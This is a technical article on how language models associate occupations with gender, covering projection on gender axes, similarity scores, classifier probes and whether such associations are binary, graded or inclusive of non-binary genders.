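# Binary or graded: how pretrained language models associate occupations with gender, and what this means for bias probes

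## What "binary" and "spectrum" mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. It learns from very large collections of writing, picking up associations between jobs and genders along with grammar and facts. These associations appear in translation. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", where English has "he" and "she", so a program translating into English has to use one or the other. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a dissertation on measuring bias in language models, gives the example of a Turkish sentence about a doctor, which is typically translated as "He is a doctor", and one about a nurse, which is typically translated as "She is a nurse".

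Researchers have measured these gender associations for about ten years, mostly on a scale from female to male. The question of whether the associations are binary or a spectrum has several meanings, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

### Words, vectors and probes

Group terms are English words that specify a gender by definition, such as "woman", "he" and "father". Occupation words are job titles that do not, such as "nurse" and "carpenter". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) calls these two kinds of words "gender specific" and "gender neutral", and counts "businesswoman" as gender specific. The distinction matters because a model can link "father" to men by learning what the word means, but a link between "nurse" and women reflects how people write about nurses.

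A static word vector is one fixed list of numbers that stands for a word in every context. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these lists from the words that appear near each word in text, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 300-number word2vec vectors computed from Google News articles. They took it as a sign of bias that "nurse" lay closer to "woman" than to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone did not count as bias, since "nurse" also lay fairly close to "man" and all three words refer to humans. Writers tend to leave out the gender they expect, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". The vector for "nurse" is still nearer the female side, so it does not merely reflect phrase counts.

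Researchers can use group terms to estimate a gender axis, a direction in vector space that runs between the male and female poles. A word's projection is the number that gives its position on that axis, and researchers treat zero as neutral.

Current language models are transformers, which compute a new list of numbers for a word each time it occurs. A transformer starts from an initial vector for "nurse" and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write what happens at layer ℓ as a running sum:

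$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other words in the text. The MLP term, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the result, h′, at each position separately. The list h at a given layer is the hidden state of "nurse". Because of attention, it can differ between "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", though how much it differs has to be measured. In GPT models, a hidden state draws only on the word itself and the words before it, so in "The nurse lost his keys" the word "his" cannot affect the hidden state of "nurse". BERT reads in both directions, so its hidden state for "nurse" can include information from "his".

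Models acquire their associations in stages. In pretraining, the model first starts with random numbers and learns to predict words across a huge body of text, including text about nurses. Fine-tuning is later training on smaller data, for a task or a style of behaviour such as following instructions. Van der Wal warns that fine-tuning can suppress an association in the output without removing it from the model. A fine-tuned model may stop writing "she" for every nurse but still associate "nurse" with women in its hidden states.

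A probe is a small model or formula that reads a property off a language model's hidden states or outputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard kind, a classifier that learns to predict a property from internal representations. For example, one might train it on the hidden states of "woman", "aunt", "man" and "uncle", labeled female or male, and then apply it to "nurse". This two-label probe can classify "nurse" only as female or male. An association score is any number that expresses how strongly a model links a word to one gender compared with another, whether it comes from a probe, a projection or the output probabilities of "she" and "he". A known weakness of probes is that they are correlational. According to Barez and colleagues, they show what can be decoded from a representation, but not whether the model uses it.

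### Three questions behind one phrase

The first question, which we can call the grading question, is whether occupation words take graded positions between the female and male poles. A graded association varies by degree, so "nurse" might lean strongly female, "librarian" somewhat less so, and "carpenter" male. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, for example, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender. They collected 640 stories per occupation across four stages of training, and a second model labelled each main character male, female or neither. The share of women among the main characters is an association score that can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each story normally has one main character with one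 gender, so the degrees appear only across many stories, and a single "she" for a nurse is not evidence against grading.

Scores would support grading if they filled the range between the poles and kept roughly the same order when the researcher changed the group terms or the prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the scores also followed an outside quantity, such as the share of women in each job, both across the whole list and among the female-leaning jobs alone. Two tight clusters with a gap between them, and an order within each cluster that changes from one measurement to the next, would be evidence against grading. Bolukbasi and colleagues published a ranking with "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" as the three most female occupations, but a ranking alone is weak evidence because random noise would also produce one.

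The sorting question is whether the model puts words and people whose gender the text states into two clusters. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found that a single model can do this well for words but unreliably for people. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and saved copies along the way. They fitted a linear classifier to each copy to find a straight boundary between the hidden states of female and male words. The boundary was clear by about the twentieth pass through the training data. They then gave the model short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked on which side of the boundary the job word fell. The pronoun did not reliably move the job word to the female side. This may be partly because "zij" also means "they" in Dutch, which makes it a less certain sign of a woman than English "she".

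Evidence for sorting would be that group terms left out of the classifier's training data fall into two groups with little between them, and that occupation words switch groups when the sentence states a gender. A continuous spread of group terms would count against sorting, and so would occupation words that stay in place whatever the pronoun. High classifier accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight boundary can also split an evenly spread row of points without error. Clean sorting is also compatible with grading, since "king" and "queen" may belong to two clusters while "nurse", "librarian" and "carpenter" are spread out between them.

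Another question is coverage, meaning whether the model represents genders that don't lie on a line from female to male. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that several gave "genderqueer" a lower probability as a description of a person than random nouns like "windscreen". This is evidence against coverage, as is using the wrong pronouns for someone after the text has supplied the right ones, which *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) documents for non-binary people. There would be evidence for coverage if "nonbinary" behaved as a description of people, distinct from both poles and from words unrelated to gender, and if the model kept to singular "they" or a neopronoun (a newer coinage such as "xe") once a person's pronouns were known. *Do They Understand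 Them?* (2025) notes that accuracy is lower for singular "they" and neopronouns than for "he" and "she", and attributes this to the rarity of these pronouns in training data.

The middle of the gender axis can't answer the coverage question, because a projection near zero doesn't necessarily indicate a non-binary gender. The word may have no connection with gender, as with "windscreen", it may apply equally to women and men, or the gender may be unknown. All of these get the same number on the axis as a gender that is neither female nor male. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, a survey of studies of gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), accordingly counted work with a "neutral" category for mixed groups and unknowns separately from work that goes beyond two genders.

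Finer grading therefore doesn't bring a model closer to covering genders beyond two. A model could write "she" for 92 percent of nurses, 71 percent of librarians and 8 percent of carpenters, and still give "genderqueer" a lower probability than "windscreen" as a description of a person. Its associations would be graded, but only between two genders. Another model could consistently use "they" for a person who uses it and still divide jobs into women's work and men's work with nothing in between.

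### What depends on the answer

Developers publish bias scores as evidence that a model is fit for use. Van der Wal's example is the model card (a published fact sheet) for Google's Gemma 1.0. In it, Google reports Winogender scores of 51.25 for the smaller model and 54.17 for the larger, and describes the safety results as within acceptable thresholds. Winogender tests whether systems match pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Van der Wal objects that Google does not explain in the card what the values represent or how it set the thresholds. Such a score does not show whether the model grades occupations by gender or sorts them into two groups, and a test that uses only "he" and "she" would not measure coverage in any case.

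Whether a model counts as biased also depends on the zero point, the score treated as unbiased. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she". Gadhia and colleagues instead compare the model with the American workforce. If nine in ten workers in a job are women, an even split is perfect by the equal-distance standard but a large error by the workforce standard. Both standards require a graded score.

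Checks on debiasing, the removal of unwanted associations from a model, can also mislead if they measure only the average lean toward one gender. In the OLMo 3 stories, each stage of training after pretraining raised the odds of a female character, to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. Stereotypes about particular occupations persisted despite this large change in the average, and there was very little change in which jobs leaned female relative to others.

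Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that the choice of two genders is not the only problem with methods based on word vectors. They also treat bias as either present or absent, and as zero-sum, so that fairness means balancing women against men. The first criticism seems overstated, because the scores Calado criticises do come in degrees, even if they lump different harms together. The second is harder to answer, because a method that makes "nurse" equidistant from "he" and "she" has met its own target, which covers only men and women. Calado also cites Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found such repairs superficial because they reduced bias on the measure used to define it but had much less effect elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues make a similar criticism of efforts that only weaken the association between occupations and gendered words.

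### How many studies use two categories

Most of the research assumes that there are two genders. Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers. In the first batch, collected in 2020, 118 of 126 papers (93.6 percent) considered only men and women. In the second, a random sample of 50 papers published in 2020 and 2021, 41 (82 percent) did. The combined figure is 159 of 176, or about 90 percent. Hafner and colleagues cite the survey for a figure of over 93 percent, which fits only the first batch. Devinney and colleagues classified just five of the 176 papers as going beyond two genders in both thinking and work, and about half never clearly defined gender. Occupation titles were used to measure bias in 38 papers, and 24 located words along a gender direction, so the assumption of two genders is directly relevant to how researchers study words like "nurse".

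A later survey found a smaller share of papers treating gender as binary. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers on languages other than English, published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 72 (68 percent) represented gender by male and female terms only, while 18 included non-binary identities and 8 included transgender ones. But only 92 of the 106 papers covered sexism, and if the 72 all belong to that group, the two-category share is 78 percent. That is still lower than the 90 percent in Devinney and colleagues' survey, though the two surveys cover different literatures, so the difference is not clear evidence of a trend.

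*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that reviews 304 papers, faults most of them for treating gender as binary and "neglecting its fluid and continuous nature". This criticism can blur the question of whether a study measures gender by degree with the question of whether it includes more than two genders. A continuous score would add degrees, but it would not represent non-binary people unless the study also looked beyond the male and female poles.

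Researchers often keep the two categories for practical reasons. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that adopts them "to be compatible with existing datasets". Gadhia and colleagues (October 2026) acknowledge that gender is not binary but use two values because the US labour statistics report only men and women. Anyone who compares a model's gender associations for "nurse" with those statistics is limited to the same two categories.

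## Projection studies: where occupation words fall between female and male terms

A projection measures where a word such as "nurse" lies on a line between female and male terms. Researchers need only a model's vectors and a short list of these terms to compute it, and much of the early evidence for graded associations came from this method. However, the formula returns a number for every word in the vocabulary, including words that have nothing to do with gender.

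### Building the axis

The simplest gender axis comes from one pair of group terms, such as the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked jobs along this axis, choosing these two words because both are frequent and have few other meanings. "Man" is less suitable because it can also be an exclamation, a word for people in general or a verb, as in "man the station". Other pairs have their own oddities, so their directions are not parallel. To reduce the influence of any one pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten, including she/he, woman/man, mother/father and Mary/John.

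The calculation starts from the centre of each pair. If $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the vectors for the female and male words in pair $i$, the centre and the two words' differences from it are:

$$c_i=\frac{f_i+m_i}{2},\qquad f_i-c_i=\frac{f_i-m_i}{2},\qquad m_i-c_i=-\frac{f_i-m_i}{2}$$

Subtracting the centre removes what the two words share. "Mother" and "father" both mean a parent, and that part of their vectors is in the centre, so what remains is mostly the difference in gender. The next step is principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first principal component is the direction $g$, one unit long, along which the pairs are furthest apart in total:

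$$g=\arg\max_{\|g\|=1}\sum_i\big((f_i-m_i)\cdot g\big)^2$$

This direction is the gender axis. The mathematics does not determine which end is female, so the researcher chooses the sign. The projection of a word $w$ is then:

$$p(w)=w\cdot g$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues first scaled every word vector to length one, so a word's projection equals the cosine of the angle between the word and the axis, and can range from −1 to +1. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "she" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is at (−0.6, 0.8). Their centre is (0, 0.8) and the axis is (1, 0), so "she" projects to +0.6 and "he" to −0.6. A job word at (0.28, 0.96) projects to +0.28, a little under halfway from zero to "she".

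Any ten pairs have some direction of greatest variation, even if they have nothing in common, so Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their result with chance. In the word2vec vectors, the first component accounted for most of the variance in the ten pair differences, and the others for much less. For ten random vectors, the shares, averaged over 1,000 draws, declined gradually from one component to the next. The group terms therefore share a direction, but this doesn't show that occupation words are spread out along it. Because all ten pairs contrast a female word with a male one, no other gender could have influenced the axis.

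"Maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end of the job ranking. "Librarian" was fourth from the female end and "nanny" seventh. Two comparisons suggest that this order is not random. Ten crowdworkers judged whether each job was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection with GloVe vectors computed from web pages instead of news, and the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.81.

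### Similarity scores and the workforce

An association score doesn't require an axis. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of a paper that *Science* published in 2017, compared each job word directly with eight female group terms (set A) and eight male ones (set B):

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\mathrm{std\,dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

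The numerator is the word's average similarity to the female terms minus its average similarity to the male terms. The denominator is the spread of its similarities to all sixteen terms. If all vectors have length one, the numerator equals the dot product of $w$ and the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector. This is a projection apart from its scale, so the two methods measure much the same thing.

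The same paper introduced a better-known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of words, such as career words and family words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The single-word score is more relevant to whether gender associations are graded because it gives each job its own position.

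Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text to score how strongly 50 one-word job names were associated with female rather than male terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in the 2015 US labour statistics. The researchers also scored 50 first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly, Jamie and Taylor. Those scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name, even though the census data on names dated from 1990.

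Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, scored jobs by comparing the distances from their vectors to the average of the female terms and the average of the male terms. In the Google News vectors, the gender makeup of each job's workforce accounted for 46 percent of the variance in the scores, a correlation of about 0.68. They also analysed vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, computed from historical books and other texts. The relationship was similar across decades, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce of about 12 percent women in each.

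Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, tested 62 occupations against official UK statistics, using vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text. They found a weaker correlation of 0.57, though later in the paper they give it as 53 percent.

None of these correlations is enough to show that the associations are graded. Suppose that the share of women is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across jobs, and that a model gives +1 to every job above 50 percent and −1 to every job below. These scores would still have a correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87, with the share of women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, which is barely higher, and the other two results are well below 0.87. A better test is the correlation among female-leaning jobs alone, where a two-valued score would show no relationship with the share of women.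 Garg and colleagues repeated their analysis on a subset of professional occupations and found almost the same correlation, but that subset includes both "nurse" and "engineer", so a split between female and male jobs could still produce it.

Garg and colleagues compared the scores with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job is. The ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variance in the scores, while workforce shares accounted for 41 percent over the same jobs. When they put both into one regression, only the ratings remained statistically significant. The vectors seem to reflect how people think and write about jobs more than who does them, so a poor match with labour statistics is not by itself evidence against graded associations.

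### Close to women and close to men

Sutton and colleagues measured each job's similarity to the average of a list of female words and, separately, to the average of a list of male words. This keeps information that a difference score discards. The two similarities rose together, with a correlation of 0.70. If the two genders were opposites in the vectors, jobs closer to female words would be further from male words.

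A likely explanation is that some job words appear more often than others in writing about individual people. Those words would be near both "she" and "he", while more technical or impersonal words would be far from both.

A job with a similarity of 0.50 to female words and 0.40 to male words would get the same difference score, 0.10, as a job with similarities of 0.15 and 0.05, although the first has strong links to both genders and the second has weak links to both.

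A correlation of 0.70 makes this a large omission. If the female and male similarities vary by equal amounts, their difference contains only 15 percent of the variation between jobs, and their sum contains 85 percent. Much of that sum may have nothing to do with gender, so a difference score doesn't necessarily miss 85 percent of the bias. But reporting both similarities would distinguish jobs strongly associated with both genders from jobs associated with neither, and it requires no extra data.

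### First names in newer models

Hidden states change with context, so applying the method to transformers takes more work. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied it to four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. All but OLMo-7B were instruction-tuned. They placed first names on the axis instead of occupation words and measured how far mentioning a job moved each name.

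To build the axis, they used Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, leaving out Mary/John because a test on names should not depend on an axis made from names. For each group term, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and made copies with the gender swapped, so that both words in a pair appeared in the same 6,000 contexts. They averaged each word's hidden states over these contexts, subtracted each pair's centre and computed the principal components.

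The first component explained only 32 to 42 percent of the variance among the pairs, depending on the model, but it still stood out from the rest. With ten pairs of random words in Llama, the explained variance instead declined gradually from one component to the next. The result was weakest for Mistral, where gender seemed to need two components.

An and colleagues then checked how much information about gender remains when a hidden state is reduced to its projection. They chose 470 first names, ranging from almost always male to almost always female, and put each into the same set of Wikipedia sentences. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether most people with a name are women or men. One classifier received the name's full average hidden state, another only its projection on the gender axis, and a third only its projection on a random direction. The table gives the percentage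 accuracy of one type of classifier, logistic regression.

| Model | Full hidden state | Gender axis | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 55.6 |

In three of the four models, one number did about as well as the full list of numbers or better. The single number probably did better in two of them because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names picks up accidental patterns. Classification using projections on the second principal component was close to chance in most models.

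This test has only two answers, but An and colleagues also compared degrees by sorting the names into ten groups according to the share of women among people with each name. They found strong linear correlations between the groups and the projections in all four models. The projections also correlated with the probability each model gave to "female" when asked whether a person with the name was male or female. The groups covered unequal ranges, from 0–2 percent and 2–5 percent up to 98–100 percent, but the researchers spaced them evenly before computing the correlations. The projections therefore follow the order of the groups, but not necessarily the raw percentages. There were also fewer ambiguous names than clearly female or male ones, so the middle of the scale has the least data.

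In the next experiment, the prompt stated that a named person had one of 28 jobs, then repeated the name and asked whether that person was male or female. In these models, only the second occurrence of the name can reflect the job, because the first comes before it. An and colleagues projected both occurrences and compared them. They also ran the prompt with "person" in place of a job to see how much the name's projection shifted without any occupational stereotype.

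Stereotypically female jobs such as "nurse" moved names toward the female end, and stereotypically male jobs such as "comedian" moved them toward the male end. The probability of answering "female" changed in the same direction. In the biographies used to rank the jobs, 90.9 percent of nurses and 21.1 percent of comedians are women. The effect was larger for ambiguous names than for clearly gendered ones, which would be expected if the models combined evidence from the name and the job, so that the job mattered more when the name was less informative. OLMo-7B was a partial exception, since even strongly gendered names did not hold their position well. It was also the only model without instruction tuning, but one model is too few to attribute the difference to that.

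These results are good evidence that occupations influence a graded quantity in the hidden states. They are less direct evidence about the position of "nurse" itself, because the measured word is always a name. The trends are also averages over groups of names, so a small shift could come from every name moving a little or a few moving a lot.

Finally, An and colleagues tested whether the projections predict biased behaviour. They took 270 real biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half of women and half of men, with names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the models for the person's occupation, which came to 3,553,200 prompts per model.

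Given the same biographies, Llama classified dietitians correctly more often when the name was more feminine (the correlation between a name's femininity and accuracy was 0.68) and pastors more often when it was more masculine (−0.55). For one biography of a nutrition coach, Llama's output was "personal trainer" with the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, but "dietitian" with Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie. About 30 percent of people named Dakota are women, compared with about 59 percent of people named Ivory. A graded difference between names can thus switch the output from one occupation to another.

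For each occupation, the researchers also computed a correlation inside the model between the projection of the name and the probability of the correct job. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between these internal correlations and the behavioural ones was 0.61 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral, 0.86 for OLMo and 0.90 for Phi.

This agreement was not reliable enough to find bias in individual occupations. The internal measure missed some biased behaviour, including for "journalist" and for "nurse", the standard example in this field. It also indicated bias for some occupations, such as "physician" and "accountant", where the predictions showed none. Like other probe results, the correlations do not establish that the models use the axis to choose an occupation.

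### Occupation words beside group terms

Plotting occupation words and female and male terms on the same axis would be the most informative way to see whether the association is binary or graded. If "nurse" lay right beside "woman", it would look like a member of the female category, while a position between "woman" and "man" would suggest a weaker association. No published plot appears to show "nurse" and "babysitter" alongside "woman" and "man" in a transformer's hidden states, either after pretraining or fine-tuning. The closest examples come from older models or use other measures.

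Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted static vectors in two dimensions. The horizontal position was the projection on the he/she axis, and the vertical position separated words that are gendered by definition from words that are not. "Nurse" and "sister" could have similar horizontal positions, but only "sister" is female by definition. Their debiasing method relies on this distinction to move "nurse" to zero while leaving "sister" on the female side.

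*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) examined ELMo, an older, non-transformer model that also computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. The researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake" and its "he" version. They took the difference between the job word's two vectors in each pair and ran a principal component analysis on these differences. Two components stood out, one separating sentences with "he" from sentences with "she" and the other separating jobs by stereotype, with "lawyer" and "developer" in one group and "cashier" and "nurse" in the other.

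ELMo therefore represented the gender of the person in the sentence at least partly separately from the gender association of the job. On a single axis that mixes the two, a nurse whom the text calls "he" could fall in the middle because the male pronoun and the female stereotype cancel out. The researchers plotted only a few selected words, too few to show whether the two groups of jobs in the plot are distinct clusters or parts of a continuous spread.

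Most Spanish job words have a female and a male form, which allows a different comparison. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, plotted both forms together with group terms such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). They needed two axes to separate grammatical gender from the gender of people, because every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, even one like "agua" (water, feminine) that doesn't refer to a person.

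For the semantic axis, which represents the gender of people, they followed the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. For the grammatical axis, they fitted a classifier to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. It predicted grammatical gender with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French. The two axes had a cosine similarity of 0.389, so they overlapped but were not the same. Zhou and colleagues then removed the grammatical part from the semantic axis:

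$$d_s=d_{PCA}-\langle d_{PCA},d_g\rangle\,d_g$$

Here $d_{PCA}$ is the original semantic axis, $d_g$ is the grammatical axis and the angle brackets denote the inner product. On the corrected axis $d_s$, most nouns for objects, such as "map" and "spoon", lay near zero. Female job forms and group terms lay on the female side, and male job forms and group terms lay on the male side. The two sets separated clearly, but these words explicitly state a gender. A form such as "enfermera" (female nurse) is more like "waitress" than like English "nurse", so its position does not show whether associations with gender-neutral job titles are graded.

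*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) tested the effect of fine-tuning BERT to reduce bias. It used the model's outputs to compute association scores between jobs and female or male person words. Before fine-tuning, "housekeeper", "nurse", "receptionist" and "secretary" had strongly positive scores with female words and strongly negative scores with male words. Afterwards, the female scores were less extreme and covered a narrower range, while the male scores stayed negative. These jobs therefore still leaned female. The scores are based on outputs rather than positions on a gender axis, so the hidden states may have changed differently. Studies of successive training checkpoints, such as *The Birth of Bias* (2022), have also looked for a gender direction in a model's input vectors.

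### What a position in the middle can mean

Suppose that "nurse" has an average projection of +0.8, on a scale where female group terms are at +1 and male ones at −1. The obvious reading is a strong but incomplete association with women. But the average could also come from a word that is at +1 in 90 percent of its contexts and at −1 in the other 10 percent:

$$0.9\times(+1)+0.1\times(-1)=+0.8$$

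An average projection of +0.8 for "nurse", on a scale from −1 (fully male) to +1 (fully female), can arise in two ways. The model can place the word at +1 in 90% of contexts and at −1 in the other 10%, in which case only the proportions are graded. It can also place the word at +0.8 in every context, in which case the association is graded each time the word occurs. The standard deviation is 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second.

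Static vectors give each word only one position, so they cannot separate these cases. This may explain a strange result in Sutton and colleagues' study, where "secretary" was among the ten or so most male occupations. News reports often use the word for senior government officials, who have mostly been men, and a static vector merges that use with the office job. A neutral position for "secretary" could also have come from blending a male-leaning meaning with a female-leaning one.

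With a transformer, researchers can project each occurrence of an occupation word separately and plot the results. A single hump around +0.8 would support a graded association, and two humps near +1 and −1 would support a mixture. The sentences should contain no other clue to gender, because otherwise the two humps may only reflect nearby words such as "he" and "she", as in the ELMo plot. Averaging over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, as An and colleagues did to place their group terms, hides this distribution.

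Every word has some projection on every direction, so another check is to repeat the analysis on random axes. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that 327 occupation words had an average distance of 0.08 from zero on the gender axis. Random vectors in a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.05, which is smaller, but not by a large factor. Real word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so a fairer comparison would use many axes built from random pairs of words. If the gender axis matters, occupations should spread out more on it than on most of the others, and their order should match workforce gender ratios or people's stereotypes more closely.

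External measures with many levels are also useful if researchers compare levels within each half of the scale, as An and colleagues' ten groups of names allow. A graded axis should distinguish names that are 60 percent female from names that are 95 percent female, whereas a two-label classifier would put both in the same class.

The order of occupations should also stay the same when different female and male terms are used. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that clear opposites such as she/he and woman/man gave the most robust scores, but even these varied. A word and its plural could fall on opposite sides of zero despite having similar vectors. If "nurse" and "nurses" can lean toward different genders, a small difference between two occupations' scores means little.

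The axis may also miss associations. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, reports that Gonen and Goldberg removed the projection on the gender axis from gender-neutral words and found that words with similar biases still clustered together. A word with a projection of zero can therefore still have stereotypically female neighbours.

### Where to put zero

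Researchers build the axis from differences between word vectors, so it has a direction but no natural zero point. Adding the same vector to every word would leave those differences unchanged but could shift every projection by the same amount. A projection of zero means only that a word is equally similar to the female and male ends of the axis, which depends on the female and male terms used to build the axis as well as on the occupation.

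Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the word "male" was on the female side of zero, though not as far as "female". They suggested that phrases like "male nurse" might explain this. If even "male" can fall on the female side, an occupation's position there doesn't by itself show that the model associates it with women.

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scored occupations in nine models by comparing them with "woman" and "man" and with "girl" and "boy". In Llama-2-70b, every occupation came out closer to the female words. A general offset between the vectors for the female and male words seems more likely than the model associating all jobs with women. Moving the zero point would not fix the ranking, though, which placed "construction worker" among the most female jobs and "cook" and "baker" among the least. In Cohere's model, "cleaner", "accountant"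 and "lawyer" were closer to "girl" than to "boy" but closer to "man" than to "woman", so the choice of group terms determined the sign of their scores.

An occupation word's position can also shift for reasons unrelated to people, such as how abstract the word is. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, placed 103,428 words and phrases on a gender axis in each of 12 models. In all 12, more abstract terms tended to lie closer to the male end, with an average correlation of −0.174 between masculinity and concreteness. The pattern persisted when they excluded words for people. A job like "philosopher" may therefore lean male partly because philosophy is abstract. The effect explains only about 3 percent of the variance, so it cannot account for the whole order of occupations, but it could change the sign for a job close to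 zero.

Zhou and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of a neutral point, which they call an anchor. They considered a pair of Spanish job words unbiased if the male and female forms are equally far from the anchor on the semantic axis. When the two forms lie on opposite sides of it, the imbalance is:

$$\big|\langle w_m,d_s\rangle+\langle w_f,d_s\rangle-2\langle w_a,d_s\rangle\big|$$

The three terms are the projections of the male form, the female form and the anchor. In an invented example, "enfermero" (male nurse) is at −0.2 and "enfermera" (female nurse) is at +0.4. With the anchor at zero, the imbalance is 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also tried using the English translation as the anchor, in a space that combines vectors for both languages. If "nurse" is at +0.1 in that space and the Spanish words have the same projections as before, the imbalance is zero, so whether the pair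 counts as biased depends on the choice of anchor.

In the real vectors, female job forms lay further from the origin than male forms, which suggests that they carry a stronger gender signal. The female forms also tended to lie further from the English translation, although "nurse" was closer to "enfermera". This suggests that English job titles usually behave more like the male forms. But an English word can have a bias of its own, which makes it a doubtful standard of neutrality, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a version in which they first removed the gender component from the English words.

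Workforce data can supply a zero point instead. Garg and colleagues found that, in the Google News vectors, the line relating scores to workforce shares put jobs with equal numbers of women and men near zero. A score of zero in those vectors can therefore be read as roughly equal employment, but Llama-2-70b, which places every job on the female side, would need its own calibration.

Moving the zero point changes neither the order of the jobs nor the distances between them, so it matters much less for grading jobs than for sorting them into two classes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, labelled 124 concepts as female or male, including a cosmetics store and a hardware store, and checked the labels against an association score from GloVe vectors. All 124 labels agreed with the score, but this check uses only the score's sign. A small shift of the zero point could reverse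 the sign for a concept barely past zero, yet that concept counts as much as one near the pole.

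## Classifier probes: what two labels recover and what they lose

Researchers also lose the degree of an association when they train a classifier on examples labelled female or male and report only its accuracy. The classifier computes a continuous score for each word before it assigns a label, so researchers can easily avoid much of this loss by reporting the scores.

### Training a linear probe

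To train a linear probe, researchers run text through a language model, save the hidden states from one layer and attach a label to each. The language model itself stays fixed. In logistic regression, the probe converts a hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{female}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The quantity $w\cdot h+b$ is the logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, and a positive logit gives the label female. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

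A support vector machine (SVM) also computes $w\cdot h+b$, but training finds the boundary with the widest gap (margin) between the two classes. Examples far from the boundary don't affect its position, and the score is not a probability.

Both kinds of probe are projections with a built-in zero point. The weights define a direction, the logit is a rescaled position along it, and the intercept sets the boundary between female and male. The direction comes from labelled examples, unlike the gender axis of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which comes from matched pairs.

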